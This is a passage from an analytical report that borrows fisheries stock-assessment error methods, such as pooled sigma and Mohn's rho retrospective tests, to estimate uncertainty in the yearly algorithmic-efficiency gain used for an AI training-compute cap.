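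Pooling 991 such deviations from all 17 stocks gave a sigma of 0.36, equivalent to a CV of 37%. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 30% below the central value and 43% above it. The error computed within each stock's latest assessment averaged 18%, about half as much.

The two measures sometimes gave opposite results. For shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish relative, the latest model's estimated error was 9%, tied with Dover sole for the smallest of the 17, but the spread among its three assessments was the largest, at a sigma of 0.92. Most of that spread came from the 2005 assessment, in which new information suggested that the fishing gear was missing many of the older fish. For four stocks, including Pacific sardine, the model's estimated error was larger than the spread among assessments.

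With so few assessments per stock, some of these differences must be due to chance. Three assessments of darkblotched rockfish agreed closely, with a sigma of 0.10, but that is weak evidence that scientists knew the stock unusually well. Ralston and colleagues therefore recommended a single pooled value for every stock. They tested whether rockfish, flatfish and the other groups needed separate values and found no support for using them. The council could also use the pooled value for stocks that scientists had assessed only once.

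Even the whiting example affects the result less than its fame suggests, because the 1985 estimates fall outside the 20-year window and whiting's sigma within the window was 0.29, below the average for the 17 stocks.

### Why 0.36 was a lower bound

Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound because it measures only the error in recent biomass. To get an OFL, scientists also have to project the stock forward to the year of the limit and multiply by an estimate of Fmsy. Both steps add error, but the calculation treated Fmsy as known exactly. It also left out the effects of climate and other species.

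Successive assessments aren't independent, because they reuse much of the same data, as Ralston and colleagues acknowledge, and often the same assumptions. If every team set natural mortality too low, their estimates could agree closely and all be wrong. The spread among assessments is a useful guide to the error only if the teams' mistakes differ.

Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2020), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, dealt with the missing Fmsy by comparing overfishing limits (OFLs). They took successive assessments of the same stock, started each from the same past year, and projected spawning biomass and the OFL forward. The starting years were 1998, 2003 and 2008, according to the thesis that contains the full analysis, *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management* (Privitera-Johnson,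 2019). For bocaccio, a rockfish, they compared the assessments from 2009, 2011 and 2015. Projecting from 2003 shows what limit each assessment would have implied for 2004 and later years.

One set of projections calculated the number of young fish each year from the size of the spawning stock alone. The other added random variation, as occurs in the sea.

| Projection | Sigma from spawning biomass | Sigma from OFL |
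|---|---|---|
| 1 year, no random variation | 0.384 | 0.562 |
| 25 years, no random variation | 0.413 | 0.502 |
| 1 year, random variation | 0.318 | 0.452 |
| 25 years, random variation | 0.360 | 0.436 |

Sigma was 21% to 46% larger for the OFL than for biomass in the same kind of projection. The OFL can be more uncertain because it also depends on how much fishing the stock can bear. The invented stock's two versions differed in that as well, so their OFLs differed more than threefold while their biomass differed by 25%. All four OFL sigmas exceed the older value of 0.36, by 21% to 56%. The Pacific Council now uses a default sigma of 0.5 for its best-assessed stocks, which means that about two-thirds of estimates should fall between 39% below the central value and 65% above it.

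### A dispute over ageing assessments

An assessment also becomes less reliable as it ages, so the council raises sigma for each year since the last assessment, which lowers the catch limit. In September 2025 its scientific committee recommended a larger increase for stocks with a natural mortality rate above 0.15, the rate at which about 14% of the fish die of natural causes each year. This makes some biological sense because a stock with faster turnover can change more between assessments.

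The fishing industry's advisers objected to the formula in the council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), calling it a "behind-the-scenes change" that the council's written guidelines did not clearly set out. They said that fishers' faith in the assessments was already at an all-time low, and asked how the formula would work for species in which males and females die at different rates. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Council Meeting Record* (2026) shows that members unanimously postponed adopting two projections that used the formula, for bocaccio and for black rockfish off Oregon, and asked for versions with the standard buffers. The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) adopted projections for both stocks in November. By then it was calling the existing increases "staleness penalties" and looking for ways to soften abrupt changes in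 the limits. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then announced that a committee would review the year's assessment process to prepare revisions to the guidelines.

The council had already begun a separate trial that would adjust sigma for the quality of each assessment. Scientists rated the data, the model and the condition of the ecosystem, and the overall rating would lower sigma to 0.25, leave it at 0.5 or raise it to 0.75. Chilipepper rockfish received the lowest value, although the reviewers had listed several unresolved problems with its model. The ratings were a demonstration and didn't change any limits. If the council adopts them, it will need a good reason for using 0.25, because Ralston and colleagues considered 0.36 a minimum even for data-rich stocks.

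### Less data, narrower error

Ralston and colleagues note that the stocks with the least data often have the smallest computed errors. Analysts with little data have to fix more of the inputs, and the calculation treats a fixed input as certain.

Suppose an analyst of the invented stock fixes r at 0.4, perhaps because a related species grows at that rate, and sets q so that the model matches the first survey exactly. Only values of K between about 193,000 and 211,000 tonnes then keep the predicted index within 3 kg of every survey result, and the OFL comes out between 20,600 and 24,500 tonnes. A second analyst who uses the same data but lets r vary must also include the slow-growing stock, whose OFL is 6,900 tonnes. The first analyst reports a much smaller error only because fixing r removed the main source of uncertainty.

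The Pacific Council's advisers agreed that uncertainty can't be lower where there is less data, so they didn't use the computed error for poorly known stocks. In 2010 they doubled the sigma of 0.36 to 0.72 for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it to 1.44 for those with very little. They chose these multipliers by judgement because such stocks had too few assessments to compare.

Assigning a stock to a class also takes judgement. In 2025 the default sigma was 0.5 for the best-assessed stocks and 1 for the next class down. The scientific committee debated at length where California quillback belonged, then left it in the best-assessed class with a sigma of 0.75.

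## Estimating effective compute and the error in the estimate

Nobody can observe the efficiency multiplier, A, directly, so researchers infer it from existing AI models or from small models they train for the purpose. They usually report how much it grows in a year, and their estimates range from about 2-fold to 60-fold, partly because they use very different methods.

### Adding time to a scaling law

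A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The usual measure is loss, which shows how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In a simplified form,

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), added the date. They treated a later model as if it had more parameters and more data than it really had. Y years after a reference date, N becomes N × e^(gY) and D becomes D × e^(hY). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so A grows by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

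"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. The paper tested about 90 versions of its formula, and the preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, or a 3.9-fold gain each year.

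Compute budgets grew steadily over those years, so the fit can't easily separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth could be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

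*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced loss with a capability score that combines 38 tests. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and his co-authors used three families of Llama, Meta's open models, because models in a family differ in size but share the same methods. On average, the score rose by 0.168 when compute increased by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 to the score each year at fixed compute, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to the 0.168, which comes from only twelve models. The factor is 4 if the calculation uses Llama 2 alone and 20 if it uses Llama 3.1 alone.

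### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

A simpler method is to pick a capability level and record the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If the first model used 10^25 FLOP and another reaches the same level with 10^24 FLOP eighteen months later, the efficiency gain is 10^(12/18), or 4.6-fold a year. This method needs no formula linking compute to capability, and it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

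With so few models at each level of performance, though, one wasteful training run can distort the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that difference reflected one month of progress in training efficiency, the same rate over a year would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244-million-fold. xAI more likely used much more compute than it needed.

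Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft treaty, applied this method in December 2025 to models from the previous three years. The yearly gain ranged from about 2-fold at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his judgement was about 60-fold. His own forecast, which also takes other evidence into account, is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, as Epoch AI reports.

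### Retraining old methods beside new ones

Researchers can also run a controlled experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced. They also removed newer features from the transformers to measure how much compute each one saved. All the changes together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold relative to the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. A regulator who multiplied together the improvements that developers report could overestimate the total saving in the same way.

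The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when Gundlach and colleagues set a more demanding performance target. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. But the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on a trend continuing to more than 100,000 times that scale. The experiments also left out data quality and any training after the first stage.

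*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at two small scales. Changes that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold, while changes designed for large models made the smallest models worse. If inspectors tested new methods only on small models, they could miss the methods that matter most.

### The published figures

Other figures come from judgement or from prices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A second 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, *The Price of Progress*, put the gain at about 3-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that this figure comes from the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. It therefore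 measures the compute needed to use a model, not to train one. Tadepalli gave it half the weight in an average of four estimates.

| Source | Method | Published | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with a time term | 2024 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Amodei | Personal guess | 2025 | 4 | None |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models | 2025 | 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
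| Whitfill and two co-authors | Statistical model | 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining old and new methods | 2025 | 2.1 | None |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score against compute | December 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher | Least compute at each level | December 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, around his forecast of 20) |
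| Epoch AI newsletter | Judgement from earlier estimates | February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | October 2026 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a study from 2024. An official who relied on the report would not know that several later estimates are well above that range.

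### Why the figures differ

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), while developers at the frontier have no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of that model's training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left distilled models out of its main estimate because the larger model's compute could distort the link between a model's capability and the compute used in its own final training run.

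The rate a regulator needs depends on where the cap is. The MIRI draft sets its limit below the compute of models already public, so developers under the cap could distil from those models. The catch-up rate therefore applies to capabilities those models already have, and the regulator can't dismiss the figures of 16 and 60 as irrelevant. The frontier rate applies to capabilities that no model has reached yet.

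Gains that appear only at large scale cause a different problem. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, a developer who just trains a bigger transformer every year will seem to be inventing better methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that share one modern design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

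A training cap defines A relative to the methods of a recent reference date, so growth measured against the methods of 2012 may be too high. A cap would also stop training runs from getting larger, which would cut off the efficiency gains that depend on scale. By Tadepalli's reading of the retraining experiments, the gains that don't depend on scale multiplied efficiency by only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. That rate is probably too low for a forecast because it leaves out better data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 survey without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would let a regulator use the rate that applies near the cap.

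Estimates also differ in how they treat reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan notes that loss from the first stage doesn't depend on this later training, so the 2.8-fold estimate leaves it out. The first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, improved on some tests as much as they would have with 10 times more compute. Estimates based on test scores include some of that gain, but companies rarely disclose how much compute the later stage took, and leaving that compute out makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

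Amodei's figure may include savings that don't reduce the FLOP needed to train a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips, sees chip utilization fall from 60% to 40%, and then engineers it back up to 60%. The company might count that as a 1.5-fold gain, although training the model takes as many operations as before.

The same essay compares GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it and costs about 600 times less to train. It suggests cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, engineering for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, together by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a rough guess, but it shows how a large fall in cost can come with a much smaller rise in A.

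Even with perfect compute records, A would depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model on a mathematics index in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A regulator worried about hacking could therefore get a different multiplier from one worried about biology.

### A sigma for one year's gain

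Fisheries scientists found that the spread among assessments indicates the error better than the interval from any single model. The same calculation is possible here with the six central figures, two from Scher and one each from Ho and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, Amodei, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Yearly gain | Natural logarithm | Difference from the mean | Squared difference |
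|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.03 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.10 | −0.93 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1.79 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 4.09 | 2.07 | 4.27 |

The mean logarithm is 2.03, which corresponds to a gain of 7.6-fold a year. The squared differences sum to about 7.2. Dividing by five gives a variance of 1.43, and its square root, sigma, is 1.2. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the true gain has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 2.3-fold and 25-fold. The sigma for well-studied Pacific fish stocks was 0.36, less than a third as large.

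The sigma of 1.2 is itself uncertain. Scher's two numbers, 16 and 60, come from the same data. Dropping the 60 reduces sigma to 0.71, and dropping the 16 raises it to 1.27. Adding the estimates of 3 from Whitfill and 2.1 from the retraining experiments gives a sigma of 1.1. Even if the original six figures were independent draws from one normal distribution, a sample that small would be compatible with a true sigma from about 0.75 to 2.9.

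The estimates aren't independent. Ho led two of the studies, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so a mistake in those data could affect several estimates at once. The spread between the estimates would then understate their error. But the studies also cover different years, and one measures the cost of running models, so part of the spread reflects differences in what they measured. The fisheries comparison avoided this second problem because every team estimated the same stock in the same year.

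Intervals based on judgement offer a rough check. An 80% interval spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the newsletter's range of 2 to 50 implies a sigma of ln(25)/2.56, or 1.26. Scher's range of 2 to 200 implies 1.8. Tadepalli's narrower range implies only about 0.4, but his calculation averages the uncertainty within each source and leaves out the disagreement between sources. The Pacific Council avoided this mistake by comparing whole assessments.

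A working value of 1.2 therefore seems reasonable for one year's gain, though it is not precise to the decimal place. Even the lowest recalculated value, 0.71, is about twice the fisheries figure and close to the 0.72 that the council's advisers chose in 2010 for stocks with only moderate data.

### How an error in the rate compounds

An overestimate of a stock raises the next catch limit by the same factor, but an error in the growth of A multiplies every year. Suppose a regulator assumes a 3-fold yearly gain and the truth is 6-fold:

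| Years since A was last measured | Assumed A | True A | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 8 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 | 16 |

On the log scale, the error after t years is t times the error in one year's gain. A sigma of 1.2 therefore becomes 2.4 after two years and 3.6 after three, so an error of one standard deviation grows from a factor of 3.3 to 11 and then 37. The errors add up this way because a regulator who has chosen the wrong method will probably be wrong in the same direction every year. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and sigma would reach only 2.1 after three years. To stop the error from accumulating, the regulator has to measure A again by testing new models with known training compute against models from the reference date. The error then depends on the quality of that measurement instead of the number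 of years since the reference date.

The rate may also be changing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic sped up over the past year. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the extra compute researchers had for experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

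Public benchmark scores can give some warning that capability growth has sped up. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical test usually detected a doubling in the pace of growth within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. If a regulator waits for stronger evidence, the error in A can grow in the meantime. If the yearly gain rose from 3-fold to 9-fold, a regulator who kept using the old rate would underestimate A by a factor of 1.3 after three months and 3 after a year.

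## Checking whether estimates are always revised the same way

The sigma of 0.36 for Pacific stocks measures how much assessments disagree, but not whether their errors tend to be in the same direction. A limit that is too high one year may be too low in another if new data are as likely to raise the last estimate as to lower it, but if new data nearly always lower the estimate, the limits are too high year after year. Scientists call a run of revisions in one direction a retrospective pattern, and they can check for one without waiting for new data.

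### Refitting the model with recent years removed

Suppose an assessment uses data up to 2026. The analyst deletes the 2026 data, fits the same model to the rest and notes its biomass estimate for 2025, which is now the final year. Then the analyst deletes 2025 as well, refits, and notes the estimate for 2024. Each shortened run gives roughly the figure that managers would have received from this model at the time. The analyst compares it with the full model's estimate for the same year. In this invented example, biomass is in thousands of tonnes:

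| Year | Estimate from data up to that year | Latest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| 2024 | 110 | 88 | 1.25 |
| 2025 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 2026 | 90 | 90 | not yet known |

Mohn's rho is the average of the ratios minus one:

ρ = (1/n) × Σ (estimate at the time / latest estimate) − 1,

where n is the number of years compared. Here it is (1.20 + 1.25 + 1.25)/3 − 1, or about 0.23. If managers had set each limit at 20% of the estimate, the fleet would have removed 24% or 25% of the stock every year without breaking a rule.

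If the 2026 estimate is too high by the same proportion, dividing it by 1 + ρ corrects it, giving 90/1.23, or about 73. This correction, called the rho adjustment, would cut the next catch limit from 18,000 tonnes to about 14,600. The latest estimates show the stock growing from 80 to 90 since 2025, but with the adjustment it instead shrinks from 80 to about 73.

The threshold for a worrying rho is partly a matter of convention. Simulations in *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (2014) led to a rule of thumb that the absolute value of rho should stay below 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the species' life history. *Enhancing data-limited assessments with random effects* (2023), an assessment of chub mackerel off Korea, used limits of 0.3 and −0.22. These limits allow nearly the same proportional error in each direction, because an estimate 30% too high must be divided by 1.3 to correct it, and one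 22% too low must be multiplied by 1.28.

Rho is also uncertain, since it is an average of a few ratios. According to *Statistical behavior of retrospective patterns* (2017), scientists lacked a method for estimating its variance. Rho can be zero even when errors are large, as when an assessment is 50% too high one year and 50% too low the next.

### Several explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a model follows 1,000 five-year-old cod. It assumes that natural causes kill 180 of them in a year, and the fleet reports catching 120, so 700 should be left. The survey estimates only 500. The survey would give the same result if the fleet had caught 200 more than it reported, if natural causes had killed 200 more than the model assumes, or if the survey's catchability had fallen so that it missed 200 live fish. After one low survey, the model can treat the gap as chance. If the surveys keep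 coming in low, the model has to lower its estimates for recent years to fit them, and a retrospective pattern appears.

In *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022) built three simulated versions of the Gulf of Maine cod stock, each with a different cause for the pattern in the real assessments. All three fit the historical data with a rho below 0.15, so the test gives no reason to prefer one explanation, although much depends on which is right.

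| Assumed cause | Share of catch reported since 2009 | Fish dying naturally each year, if unfished | Maximum sustainable yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing catch | 44% | 18% | 9,198 |
| Higher natural mortality | 100% | 36% | 657 |
| Both | 80% | 33% | 1,436 |

If boats are hiding more than half of their catch, the stock could eventually yield 14 times as much as it could if the fish are dying of natural causes. The remedies also differ, because better reporting would not reduce natural deaths. Huynh and colleagues add that fixing the cause can raise or lower the biomass estimate. A positive rho therefore shows that something in the model or data is wrong, but not that the true stock is smaller than the estimate.

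### Revisions in 230 stocks

Analysts can also compare the assessments that managers actually received, although the model often changes from one to the next. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues did this with 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. They compared 756 estimates of spawning biomass, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the estimates for the same years in each stock's latest assessment. To put all the stocks on one scale, they divided each biomass by the highest level on record for the stock, a stand-in for its unfished size.

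On average, the older assessments put this relative biomass 11.5% above the latest figure. If the latest assessments are correct, the older ones were too high for 152 stocks (66%) and too low for 77. In 17% of cases the older estimate was more than 1.5 times the latest one, and in 8.5% it was more than double.

The errors were largest for the most depleted stocks. In a statistical model fitted to all the comparisons, the estimate made 14 years earlier for a collapsed stock, at a tenth of its highest level, was twice the hindsight estimate. For a stock at its highest level, the earlier estimate was about a fifth too low.

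Older assessments of overfished stocks generally showed biomass rising in their final two years, but later assessments of the same stocks no longer showed the rise. Edgar and colleagues call these apparent increases "phantom recoveries". They occur for the same reason as the growth from 80 to 90 in the invented example, where the estimate for the final year is too high but the estimates for earlier years have already been revised down. Managers would then believe that the stock is larger than it is and that their current limits are working.

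Edgar and colleagues also estimated that if the latest assessments were biased by as much as the older ones, the number of collapsed stocks would rise from 13 to 24. Their summary reports this as "85% more stocks", which is correct, but the increase is only eleven stocks.

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) blame standard models for overestimating how productive a depleted stock can be. Citing North Sea sole, they ask why scientists did not correct estimates they already knew were biased. When there is strong doubt, they advise using the lower end of the estimate's range instead of the middle.

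### The dispute over the comparison

Other fisheries scientists criticized the findings. Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called them "invalid", partly because the latest assessment may be as wrong as the earlier ones, according to *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in West Hawaii Today. Cadrin has since published the journal article *Misinterpreting retrospective inconsistency in fishery stock assessment* (2025). Huynh and colleagues similarly avoid the term "retrospective bias" because nobody knows the true size of the stock.

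Cadrin is right that a revision isn't a measured error. But if both sets of estimates were right on average, the revisions would roughly cancel across 230 stocks, and they don't. Either the older estimates were too high on average or the latest ones are too low. The first is more likely, because the latest assessments use several more years of catch and survey data on the same fish. That advantage disappears if both assessments share a fault, such as missing the same unreported catch.

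Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington told the same newspaper that many managers already check past estimates and correct for a tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that the bias had shrunk in recent assessments. Hilborn could still be right, because managers may apply the correction to the catch limit without changing the published biomass estimate.

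A more technical objection is that the way Edgar and colleagues sorted stocks can create a difference between overfished and healthy ones where there is none. They called a stock overfished if its latest assessment put it below 40% of its highest level. Suppose a large group of stocks are all truly at 40%, and each assessment independently has an equal chance of reporting 32% or 50%. Among stocks whose latest figure is 32%, half the older assessments also reported 32% and half reported 50%, so the older figures are on average 25% higher (using a geometric mean, as Edgar and colleagues did). Among stocks whose latest figure is 50%, the older figures are on average 20% lower. The older assessments therefore appear to have overestimated the "overfished" stocks and underestimated the "healthy" ones, although the assessments have no bias.

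Edgar and colleagues checked for this by sorting the stocks by their status five years before the final assessment year, and reported that the results "changed little". That is reassuring, but if the earlier status also came from the latest assessment, the check removes only part of the problem. A model that underestimates a stock in 2018 will usually underestimate it in 2013 as well. Sorting by a third assessment, used for nothing else, would be a stronger check.

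Sorting can't explain the overall figure of 11.5%, because the two effects in the imaginary group cancel when all the stocks are pooled. The evidence for a modest average overestimate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a twofold overestimate in collapsed stocks, a figure that sorting may have inflated. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* accepts that there is "no consensus on the prevalence of bias in assessments", even though Pew had awarded fellowships to two members of the team.

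### Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, scientists can compare an assessment with the true stock instead of with a later assessment. In *Climate impacts on fished populations*, Neubauer, A'mar and Dunn (2023) simulated populations of fast-living and slow-living fish whose growth, births and natural deaths varied with temperature and food supply. They generated catch and survey data for 50 years of fishing, then fitted a standard assessment model that largely ignored this variation.

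On average the assessments were almost unbiased, but individual assessments commonly estimated a stock's status at twice or half its true value, especially for the fast-living fish. When the sea warmed and food became scarcer, the errors tended to be overestimates. Edgar and colleagues also found more overestimation in regions that were warming quickly.

These simulations are evidence against the idea that assessment models are inherently optimistic. They are weaker evidence about real assessments, because the simulated data were unusually good. Random errors were only 2% in the catch and 10% in the survey index, no boat hid its landings, and no one had a reason to prefer an optimistic result. If real assessments are biased upwards, the cause may lie in the data and the analysts' choices. Edgar and colleagues suggest both technical faults and confirmation bias as causes, the latter meaning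 that analysts adjust a model until it matches what they expect.

Neubauer and colleagues also looked for warning signs that would separate good assessments from bad ones, such as a trend in how badly the model fitted the survey, but found none that worked consistently. They cite the 2014 simulations as showing that the direction and size of a retrospective pattern are largely unrelated to those of the actual error, which matters for the rho adjustment.

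A wrong model can also pass the test. In *An investigation of factors affecting inferences from and reliability of state-space age-structured assessment models*, Miller, Britten and colleagues simulated 100 histories for each of 72 versions of a typical groundfish stock from the north-eastern United States. They fitted newer assessment models, which allow quantities such as natural mortality to drift from year to year, and deliberately gave some of them wrong assumptions. The retrospective patterns of the incorrect models "were not large". A flexible model can compensate for a wrong assumption by letting the wrong quantity drift, so a low rho is weaker evidence that the model is right than it would be for an older, more rigid model.

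### Adjusting the estimate or averaging the models

Managers still have to set a limit when they can't find the cause of a pattern. Huynh and colleagues tested two ways of doing so on Gulf of Maine cod and New England pollock. Each stock had two competing assessment models, and all four models had a positive rho. The simulated managers used either model unadjusted, used either with the rho adjustment, or averaged the catch advice from the two unadjusted models. Each simulation ran for 50 years, with a new assessment every three years.

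For cod, the adjustment substantially reduced overfishing and left more spawning fish. When natural mortality had risen, the simulated stock generally survived with the adjustment but crashed without it, and averaging did not prevent the crashes. Even with the adjustment, the fleet overfished this stock more often than not, because the limits were still too high for such an unproductive stock.

When missing catch was the only problem, the choice of model mattered more. The model that assumed high natural mortality brought the stock back above half of its target biomass with or without the adjustment, even though that assumption was false. Averaging the two models gave a result in between.

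Pollock biomass was likely to stay above half of the target level even without any adjustment, so the adjustment mainly reduced catches in the first ten years. Huynh and colleagues describe this as giving up catch to lower the risk of overfishing. For a fixed fishing pressure, the rho adjustment cuts the catch limit by ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 19% at the rho of 0.23 in the invented example. A fleet would notice a cut of that size, and the pollock stock would have gained little from it. Averaging again fell between the two models in both catch and risk.

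The pollock simulations also show that the adjustment can move an estimate away from the truth. The model with the larger positive ρ had past biomass estimates that were already lower than the biomass in all three simulated versions of the stock, and dividing by 1 + ρ lowered them further. For cod, the adjustment moved the estimates in the right direction, because by 2018 every simulated version had fewer spawning fish than either model estimated. The case for the adjustment therefore rests more on consequences than on accuracy, because omitting it could destroy the cod stock, while applying it needlessly to pollock reduces the catch somewhat for a time.

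Managers may be able to learn the cause later. Huynh and colleagues tried to identify the simulated cause from two indicators, the share of mature fish in the survey and the value of rho at each assessment. For cod under the better procedures, they were right 50% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. For pollock, they often did no better than guessing.

Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) found that catch targets in the real New England groundfish fishery had been too optimistic. These targets and a fall in the number of young fish had slowed the rebuilding of the stocks and deprived the fleet of potential catches and income. The causes of the overestimates were still unknown.

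### What the test would need for training compute

A regulator could run the same test on the efficiency multiplier, A. It would choose one method of estimating A, fix the set of capability tests and the reference date, and publish a dated estimate each year. A year later it would run the method again with the newer models included and record the new estimate for the earlier date. After several rounds it could calculate rho.

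The published efficiency figures can't replace this record because they use different methods and cover different years. They have moved both up and down since 2024, but even a steady trend would have been weak evidence that estimates are always revised the same way. The second study that Ho led isn't a revision of the first, because the first measures how well models predict text and the second uses a score from capability tests.

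Researchers could run a partial version of this check now. Ho's first study fitted its formula to models with known dates, so researchers could remove the models from 2023, refit the formula, then remove those from 2022 and refit it again, and so on. This would show whether the formula itself produces one-sided revisions. It would miss revisions to the data, because today's database already includes corrections to earlier compute figures. To include those revisions, the regulator would have to save a copy of the database with every estimate.

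The warning sign is a negative rho, the opposite of the sign in a fishery. The cap is L/A, so it was too loose if later estimates of A are higher than the ones the regulator used. Suppose the regulator estimated A at 3, 9 and 27 in three successive years, and the latest run gives 4, 12 and 36 for the same dates. Each original estimate is 0.75 times the revised one, so rho is −0.25, and a model trained exactly at the cap had 1.33 times the intended effective compute. If the next estimate is 81, the adjusted value is 81/0.75, or 108. With L at 10^24, the cap falls from 1.23 × 10^22 to 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A regulator who prefers the fisheries sign can calculate rho from 1/A, which takes the place of biomass in the formula for the limit.

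One company's disclosure gives a reason to expect revisions in this direction, though it isn't enough to establish a pattern. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Correcting them would raise A unless the totals for older models fell by as much.

The cod and pollock results support applying the adjustment when it tightens the cap, even if the cause is still unknown. They give less support for using it to loosen a cap when past estimates of A look too high. The equivalent step in a fishery is raising the catch because rho is negative. Huynh and colleagues warn that this can be seen as high risk, though refusing to do it can also be too cautious. In the example above, a needless adjustment would lower the cap by a quarter, which developers would make up in about three months at 3-fold progress a year.

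## Independent review of the assessment model

A retrospective test removes years of data but keeps the model's structure, so it can't show whether a different structure would give a better estimate. Fisheries bodies ask reviewers who did not build the model to judge that. Full reviews are expensive, so most assessments don't get one. In a benchmark assessment, analysts may change anything, including the data, the equations and the values they fix in advance, and outside reviewers examine the result. In an update, analysts only add recent data to a model that has already passed review.

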